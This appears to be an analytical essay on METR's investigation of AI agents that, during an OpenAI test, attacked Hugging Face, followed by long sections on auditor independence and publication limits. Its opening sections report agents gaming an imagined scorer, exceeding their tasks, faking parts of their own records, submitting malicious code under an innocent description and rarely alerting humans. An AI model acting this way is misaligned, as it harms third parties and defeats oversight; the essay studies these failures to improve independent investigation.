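METR's six days at OpenAI were originally scheduled as two. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more. It delivered the full set of messages late on the last day. In its first draft, METR said it couldn't draw confident conclusions. On the second visit, METR took 15 random messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in its transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity.

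OpenAI then invited the team back and provided about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search that METR could inspect. This time METR could link 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its collection. It concluded that those agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. (A sample of 100 with one miss really only establishes about 95% or more, but that is still a huge improvement on 30%.)

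METR discovered only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after two days, as planned, METR's report would not have included this finding.

Six of the seven agreed questions covered which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The period under review formally began on 26 June, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July. Fortune gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which fairly describes what METR could study.

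METR couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report contained more than 100. It also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the text. Even with the limit on excerpts, readers learned far more about the agents' reasoning from METR's report than from OpenAI's, which quotes essentially none of it, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out.

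### What METR concluded

The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs can't be exploited in the way the task demands. METR found that agents given impossible tasks usually started the cheating. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject those answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

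Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the agents wanted to steal solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Interest in the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't check these classifications closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate, so I would treat the ranking as tentative.

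Some agents also deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Exceptions included an agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

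About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but all those METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were also trying to hide their actions from people.

| Claim or question | METR's evidence | How well the access could test it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 joined the attack | Nearly complete messages and transcripts | Well, though the counts are approximate |
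| Many agents knew the attack was outside their task | Their written reasoning | Well, but METR can't say exactly how many |
| Most wanted information about the scorer | An AI model's classification of 100 agents | Partly; nobody checked it in detail |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI searches of all the transcripts | Partly; a few serious cases could have escaped the search |
| Agents didn't manage to rewrite their past records | AI searches, up to 13 July | Partly; a successful rewrite might leave no trace |
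| Impossible tasks contributed to the misbehaviour | The agents' reasoning and the order of events | Partly; METR couldn't rerun the main model on solvable tasks |
| How training produced the behaviour | None | Not at all |
| Whether the agents would have done something worse | None | Not at all |
| Whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate | None | Not at all |

Several of the "partly" entries have the same cause. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (roughly, words or parts of words), and the team could read only a small fraction of them, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol produced well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that METR didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent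 description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of Sol lying but isn't confident it would have noticed.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter objected that this method would fail completely if the models really were scheming together, which seems right. Future investigators could have a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis. Companies may refuse to send transcripts to a competitor, but they could run an openly available model on their own machines.

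The questions about training matter most for preventing another attack, and only OpenAI has been able to investigate them. Its inquiry found evidence that training may inadvertently have played a part, according to Axios. METR didn't have the access it needed to check this, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. One OpenAI researcher mentioned to METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's requests so readily, but looking into this was out of scope.

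### What a thorough investigation would need

METR had set out its own standard on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder describes the proposal, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. An investigation should establish what the agents did and why, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It should also trace the behaviour to its causes, if possible to specific training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

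For this, METR wanted investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved, and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- see complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data for similar incidents.

For still deeper investigations, it suggested retraining models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

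At OpenAI, METR interviewed nine researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly complete transcripts for the main period. It couldn't run the main model, and its agreement didn't include tracing the causes in training. The investigation therefore covered most of METR's questions about what happened but almost none of those about causes or remedies.

METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. By that standard the August report is a good first investigation, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent for independent investigations. But by late November METR had listed no fuller investigation of the incident among its publications. The report also left out whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern, which is an important omission because METR had counted 44 cases, across several developers,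 of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

Anthropic has reported its own incidents of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and in September it agreed to an inquiry by METR. As of late November, METR's list showed nothing from that inquiry. METR's staff have had much broader access at Anthropic since October, so they might be able to examine the incidents' causes in training, if the terms of the inquiry allow it.

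### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, partly because it caused no deaths or injuries. Goyal and colleagues point out that the law also excludes catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour during an evaluation, and the agents were taking part in one. Exempting evaluations makes sense while the misbehaviour stays inside the test, since tests exist to provoke it, but it makes much less sense once the agents are on somebody else's servers.

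The lack of a reporting requirement also affects how freely outsiders can investigate. METR acknowledges in a footnote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Investigators would have less reason to worry about this if companies had to report such incidents anyway.

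Even with a duty to report, the company would still write the account of the incident. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has in accident investigations, with a law requiring companies to grant both once an incident is severe enough. OpenAI was free to set the dates and questions of the investigation into its own agents, a freedom an airline would be unlikely to have after a crash.

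### What to secure early

On 6 July, the day before the test began, OpenAI replaced the system that agents had been misusing. This was a reasonable repair, but it erased the messages agents had left there, which were evidence from the weeks before the attack. OpenAI copied the later messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter them. METR thinks tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct the timing.

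An investigator should first request a copy of everything, made before repairs start and stored where no agent can reach it. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. Investigators should also ask how the company selected any records it hands over. METR's method of tracing random messages back to their authors is a good check because the company doesn't choose the sample.

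When a model has attacked another company, its developer should preserve the exact version, with its instructions and tools, and agree to let investigators run it under supervision on an isolated system. Locking the model away is sensible, but its transcripts can't show what it would have done if the task had been possible, or if an agent had been offered a way to contact a human. Investigators will also need a lot of computing power. METR could work through its largest set of transcripts only because OpenAI raised its usage limit tenfold between the first and third visits.

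Several of OpenAI's researchers told METR in interviews that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, which METR couldn't have learned from the July transcripts. Investigators should interview staff early, while memories are fresh and before anyone leaves or, like METR's technical contact, loses their job.

On 3 August, METR proposed a broader set of data and offered to continue without it if the report described the gaps. OpenAI accepted that offer at first, to save time, but supplied most of what METR wanted less than two weeks later. The investigation's questions stayed the same throughout. METR found that a later group of agents had rediscovered the message board after 13 July and adopted the earlier group's methods, but it didn't investigate because the agreed period had ended. An agreement could let investigators widen their questions to follow the same agents,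 models or message boards beyond the original dates. It could also require the company to give written reasons for any refusal and allow the investigators to publish them.

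## Keeping auditors independent of the companies that hire them

METR took no fee from OpenAI for investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, but its worry about discouraging future invitations still influenced its judgement. Refusing a company's money therefore doesn't make an auditor fully independent of it.

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could bias an auditor's judgement. An audit involves hundreds of small decisions, such as whether to spend another day on an odd transcript, and even an honest auditor who would prefer a clean result can favour that result in most of them without noticing. Readers can rarely detect this bias in the finished report, so rules on conflicts mainly concern the auditor's circumstances.

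### Where the pressure comes from

In most industries the company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. Brundage and colleagues say that this kind of competition turned some financial auditing into rubber-stamping before the 2008 crisis. Paying the same fee whatever the result removes the most obvious incentive to go easy on the company, but the auditor still wants to be hired again.

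Evaluators of frontier AI also depend on access. Only a handful of companies have the models they want to study, and even a charity that takes no money from those companies can't do its work if they stop giving it access. Brundage and colleagues think this could push assessors to soften critical conclusions. This pressure is harder to police than financial pressure, because a company that has tired of an evaluator can delay the next project without cancelling anything.

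An auditor may also sell other services to the company it audits. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, so a dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding large debts.

An auditor's own staff may also have conflicts of interest. Many experts on frontier AI used to work for a developer and still own shares in it, which they may be unable to sell quickly while the company is private. Others hope to work for a developer, which can pay far more than a nonprofit, and the people best placed to hire them are often those whose work they are reviewing. Friendships can also make staff less critical, since it is unpleasant to write that a friend's team was careless.

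### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure and report their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

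The researchers took 473 factories and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
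- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. The independent measurements showed that 59% did. False readings clustered just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as innocent error.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

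Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is probably the most useful finding for AI, because it suggests that the same auditors will behave differently when someone other than the company they audit chooses, pays and checks them. Hiring an auditor with a good reputation is therefore a poor substitute for these safeguards.

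The experiment can't show which change had the most effect, because the factories got them all together. A company that pays its evaluators through a pool but still picks them has adopted only part of the package that worked. The 7% and 59% figures also don't measure how often AI evaluators slant their findings. Nobody has run a comparable test on them, and several have published conclusions unfavorable to the companies.

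Checking an auditor's work would be much harder in AI than sending a second technician to the same chimney, because the company may have replaced the model or, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face, made it inaccessible. Many of the important conclusions are also judgments rather than measurements, so two careful, honest teams could read the same evidence and disagree about whether a risk is "low".

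Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace one another. If an overseer assigned today's AI evaluators at random, it might send specialists in AI deception to test a safeguard against bioweapons. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish factories once it saw their real numbers, which presumably helps explain why they cleaned up. An honest report on an AI company may not reach anyone with that power.

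Spot checks would probably transfer best to AI audits, provided the company preserves the evidence. Suppose an overseer rechecks a random 20% of an auditor's findings. An auditor who falsifies one finding has an 80% chance of escaping detection, but the chance falls to about 33% for five false findings (0.8⁵) and 11% for ten. Random checks are therefore much more likely to catch repeated falsification than a single false conclusion, so an overseer should always recheck the most important conclusion and choose the rest at random.

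### Financial auditing after Enron

American lawmakers chose a less drastic reform for financial auditors. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, public companies still pay their auditors, but the law weakens management's hold over them:

- A committee of independent board members hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The auditor can't sell the client certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, and the committee must approve most of the rest in advance.
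- The partner who leads the audit has to hand over after five years.
- If someone who worked on the audit becomes the company's chief executive or a top finance officer, the firm generally can't audit that company until a year has passed.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, inspects audit firms and can punish them.

AI companies could adopt the first rule without waiting for a law. At OpenAI, the board committee that already hears Transluce's disputes could also approve Transluce's staff and decide its requests for access. The executives whose work is under review would then have less control over the reviewers. The committee would need its own advisers, or it would have to ask the same executives which evaluators were competent.

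The limits on consulting would be harder to apply in AI than in accounting, because evaluation and consulting overlap more. When a team finds a fault in a training run, the company naturally asks it how to fix the fault. If the team helps with the repair, it shouldn't later certify that the repair worked.

### Shares, income and job moves

Brundage and colleagues adapt several of these rules to frontier AI. Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and should disclose any indirect interests. Other team members should disclose any direct equity they hold. The paper leaves edge cases to more detailed standards. For example, a fund that tracks the stock market may include small stakes in several AI companies, and a ban on owning such funds would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

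Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. There are hardly enough frontier developers for one such firm, let alone several competing ones. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or audit firms that also do other work.

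A revenue limit on its own favours big consultancies, which can meet it easily and may have worse conflicts of interest elsewhere. It also doesn't measure dependence on access. An evaluator could get 2% of its income from a company and still have no research programme without access to that company's systems.

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and their auditors, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task for an audit that somebody else leads. They note that the official leader might then be a front for the former employee, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because requiring signatures has improved results in financial auditing.

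The cooling-off rule for people leaving an evaluator would deter some good researchers from taking the job. Someone at METR who has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, would have to avoid two of the largest employers in the field for the whole period. A ban on discussing jobs with a company while assessing it would restrict researchers much less, because someone who received an attractive offer could still discuss it after leaving the project.

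### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, requires that the company under review not control the evaluator, organisationally or financially, and that payment not depend on the findings. Evaluators must also publish and follow a policy on conflicts of interest, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. METR has used the standard in a report, and Transluce plans to use it to describe the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

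Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious loopholes. The checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", so it can miss someone who left the company last month or has an offer to join it next month. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

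The gap has already mattered. According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the form still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, which was literally correct. As evidence, Bak-Coleman links to METR's own list of disclosures, so METR apparently told readers about the talks even though the checklist didn't cover them. Disclosure was the right minimum, but moving the person off the project would have been better. Bak-Coleman also describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report on GPT-4o, and another who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI.

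Another loophole in AEF-1 is that a competitor of the company under review could control the evaluator. The ban on control covers only the company itself, and a competitor's equity stake would only require disclosure. This matters because a company might gain as much from a damning report on a competitor as from a favorable one on itself. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines, under which someone with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

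Bak-Coleman argues against the checklist with a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares to his sister, takes money from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from his sister while he assesses her company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts probably would, if the evaluator took it seriously, but people tend to answer the questions on a checklist and disclose nothing else.

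A few more questions would close most of these loopholes. The checklist could cover the past four years, any job talks, and ties to competitors or close relatives. The fear of losing future access is harder to address through AEF-1, because every evaluator has that problem and the disclosure would be the same in every report.

### Four evaluators and their ties

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a reasonable test, but the evaluators now working with Anthropic and OpenAI have different arrangements, most of which fit poorly with at least one independence rule.

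| Evaluator | Money or help from the company | Other ties | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | Fees | Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, including Anthropic's | Payment through somebody else, and separate teams for consulting |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | No fee; computing power, devices and workspace | Large donations from employees of Anthropic, a competitor | Disclosure of money from investors and former employees too |
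| METR, at Anthropic and OpenAI | No fee; free use of models | Friends at AI companies; a shared research centre; some donors with links to Anthropic | An outside review of personal ties |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | An investment from Anthropic; reported takeover interest from OpenAI | A clear label saying that the work is partly a service to OpenAI |

**Accenture.** Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The announcement doesn't say that Anthropic's whole share will go to Accenture. Even if it did, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of about $70 billion, far below any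 usual limit on the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to help large organisations adopt Anthropic's model Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess, and it is hard to see how Accenture could meet that condition. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, its parent company, Accenture, might have to tell its own clients.

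Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting this, but the admission also makes the arrangement harder to defend if it is still in place in a few years.

Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. For an auditor, 32% would be more than twice the usual limit on the share of fees from one client.

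Donors aren't clients, and employees who give their own money may have different views about their employer. But many Anthropic employees own shares in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, and Transluce is now assessing OpenAI. The risk is that Transluce will be too harsh on OpenAI, or too gentle on Anthropic if it ever assesses that company, rather than that it will favour the company that gave it access.

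Readers can have this argument only because Transluce published the percentages, which is more than most organisations disclose. The policy also bars anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. A spouse's or dependant's interest counts as well. The figures could still miss donors with a stake in a developer, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money. The total would exclude a founder who left the day before with all their shares, as well as an outside investor.

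Goodfire works mainly as a service to OpenAI's researchers, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may no longer hold the stake. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

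The company turned down OpenAI's $5 billion offer, which is decent evidence that it wants to stay separate. But OpenAI might make another offer, and a company that could one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The argument over METR

METR attracts the most criticism, partly because Amodei named it as an example when he compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is not independent enough for the comparison to hold, even setting aside its size and powers.

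METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and thinks METR might have to withdraw altogether if the same standard applied to its staff and managers.

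Gyges also objects to METR's finances, including its free use of AI companies' models, for which other customers pay a great deal. METR's donors also link it to Anthropic, though less directly. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety work and paid for the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's own main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but METR recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

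The monetary value of the free model use is probably the least important of these points. METR used about $400,000 worth while investigating the Hugging Face attack, but it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to buy a lot of model use. It couldn't buy access to a model that a company hasn't released. The chain of donors shows that the field is small and closely connected, but not that anyone in it has asked METR for a kinder report. Donors who fear AI might even prefer an alarming one.

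The social ties are the strongest part of the case because they are direct, METR acknowledges them, and no contract can remove them. A separate essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), applies METR's own conflict policy to METR. Under the policy, staff are supposed to list every potential conflict and ask whether an unaffiliated "reasonable person" who read the list would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman asks how that person would feel if oil or tobacco companies had similar ties to the groups that evaluated them. Most people would probably trust those groups less, whatever they thought of the individuals.

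The main reply is that very few other people could do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluated frontier AI full time, including those in government. They warn that excluding every expert who holds shares could leave too few qualified auditors. An accountant with no friends at Anthropic may be impeccably independent and have no idea that a model can recognise a test. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, over the company's early warning threshold. (Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among Brundage's co-authors, so the paper itself comes partly from the small group whose expertise it describes.)

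Using METR makes sense because expertise is scarce, but its assessments still need safeguards against conflicts of interest. METR could keep people with close friends at a company off that company's assessments, or let them contribute technical work while somebody else writes the conclusions. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would be cheap, and METR could keep the details private while someone outside its social circle judged whether they mattered.

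The excuse should also get weaker with time. Brundage and colleagues note that academic researchers already have many of the technical skills and could train for the rest. With $71 million in new commitments at METR and $2 billion planned by Anthropic and Accenture, auditors can hardly claim in five years that they couldn't afford to train anyone new. Recruiting people from other places would make auditors more independent than another disclosure form would.

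### Choosing and paying auditors from outside

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Brundage and colleagues had hoped for progress towards other payment models by the end of that year. Several people have proposed such models.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum organising the first contributions. At $1 million each, yearly audits of ten companies at the second assurance level would cost $10 million. That is 5% of what Anthropic alone expects to spend each year on building evaluation capacity, so money needn't be an obstacle.

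A funding pool run by the companies would stop an auditor from depending on a single company, but the auditor would still depend on the industry. If an evaluator's findings embarrassed every member, the members might change the fund's priorities. A compulsory levy spent by an independent body would be safer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would handle accreditation and funding and protect evaluators' independence.

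Insurers could pay for audits instead. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they should want an accurate audit more than a flattering one. This works best for ordinary losses, such as when an AI agent deletes a customer's data. Insurers have much less reason to pay for a thorough search for risks of a disaster that could bankrupt everyone involved, because their losses stop at the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend a particular funding model, because there is so little evidence on how the options perform.

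Paying auditors from a pool doesn't settle who picks them. With so few evaluators, fully random assignment would often produce a bad match, but an overseer could list the teams qualified to check a particular claim and choose one at random. If only one team qualifies, a fixed term would help, because an auditor has little to gain by pleasing a company that must keep it for three years and can't reappoint it afterwards. The drawback is that the auditor leaves just as it has come to know the company well.

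Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The nonprofit could ask a second auditor, with the same access, to repeat part of an audit, which would be the closest AI equivalent to the technicians' repeat measurements in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues would give many of its board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and let several governments appoint and remove members so that no single government could take it over.

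### Government testers

Government testers don't depend on company fees, but political pressure can still compromise their independence. The US testing centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former government officials made the claim anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

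The centre was already weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and far less than METR raised in six months. The government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

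Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is an equal danger that it would skew findings against a company it dislikes. The administration has already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and a company in a political quarrel with the president could reasonably wonder whether a bad test result was about safety. An informal reporting line is particularly hard to check, because outsiders cannot see what the White House asked for or whether the staff agreed.

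Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and it could clearly use both. Ministers oversee the UK's AI Security Institute too, so a link to elected politicians doesn't by itself make a tester useless. The British institute publishes more about its methods and findings than the American centre does, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing if politics has affected them. The American centre could regain some trust by committing to publish at least a short result for every model it tests, on a date set before anyone knows the result.

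## What auditors may publish

An auditor with no conflicts of interest may still have to leave the best evidence out of the report, because evidence of a risk often reveals trade secrets or helps attackers. To show that AI is speeding up a company's research, an auditor would want to publish how much computing power goes into each stage of training and what the company gets for it, but a competitor could use those figures to plan its next model. To show that a monitor misses some misbehaviour, the auditor would want to publish an example that got past it, but an attacker could copy that example.

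AI models could copy what auditors publish, since they learn from published text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) ends with a string of characters that developers can search for if they want to keep the document out of their training data.

A flaw is much less dangerous to describe once the company has fixed it, and training methods become less sensitive as they go out of date. Evaluators can therefore reasonably ask for an expiry date for each redaction.

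The usual contract terms don't separate merely embarrassing information from the rest of what a company keeps private. When METR assessed Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the report. Nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a term this broad would also cover a finding that a manager had ignored a warning.

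### The October negotiations

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

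The companies feared that evaluators working on site would take secrets to competitors. One idea discussed was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work, which would make frank conversations with staff harder. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule would be much less of a burden if it applied only to individuals.

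*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all of its work, because evaluators it already knows choose their own methods, reach their own findings and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

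The account of the talks comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of it. New firms probably make more mistakes, though Anthropic could correct those by commenting on a draft. A right of approval would also let it hold back an accurate report, perhaps from an evaluator so little known that nobody would notice the report was missing. Readers of a new evaluator's first report on Anthropic have reason to check whether the company had to approve it.

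Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and 春夏冬 reported that Anthropic had no veto over them. Anthropic still controlled much of the evidence.

### What the agreements allow

METR's terms at Anthropic have improved since its first review of this kind, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The table compares METR's terms with Transluce's at OpenAI.

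| Agreement | The company's power before publication | What the evaluator can say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for Anthropic, October 2025 | Advance review, which METR understood informally as a check for confidential information | Its opinion of the redactions in Anthropic's own report |
| METR's review for Anthropic, March 2026 | Redaction of sensitive information, and a general veto | That the review was taking place, and whether Anthropic redacted anything |
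| METR's assessment at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | An advance copy, requests for redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

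Anthropic didn't veto METR's review in March. METR rephrased one minor point about how the training of two models differed, and said it wanted Anthropic to have only redaction rights, not a veto, over future reviews. METR could tell people throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared. Published reviews can't show how often companies use a veto, because vetoed reviews aren't published.

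Advance review can soften a report even without redactions, because the company can fix its own document while the auditor is still writing. The March review therefore lists the objections METR dropped after Anthropic's revisions, including two significant ones. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of another Anthropic report and an updated version, and recommended the original. METR had found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests of the model. Someone who read only a revised final version would have missed how weak Anthropic's first argument was.

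Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish facts from conversations with employees only if OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can confirm them independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team dropped a test after a bad result. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it and the company can't later dismiss it as hearsay. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo needs documents to confirm it, and may not have access to them. The rule keeps out honest mistakes, but it works worst for the facts a company would most like to deny. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing how many statements it submitted and how many the company confirmed, disputed or left unanswered.

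Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. The public therefore won't see some of the evidence that embedded evaluators are best placed to collect. A fairer rule would end the ban on each model's results when OpenAI releases that model or a close successor.

OpenAI's board committee will get Transluce's complete findings, but legislators and other companies that may have the same problem won't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena METR's full report on Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Giving a regulator a confidential copy would be a more orderly way to achieve the same thing, provided the regulator had staff who could understand it.

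### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

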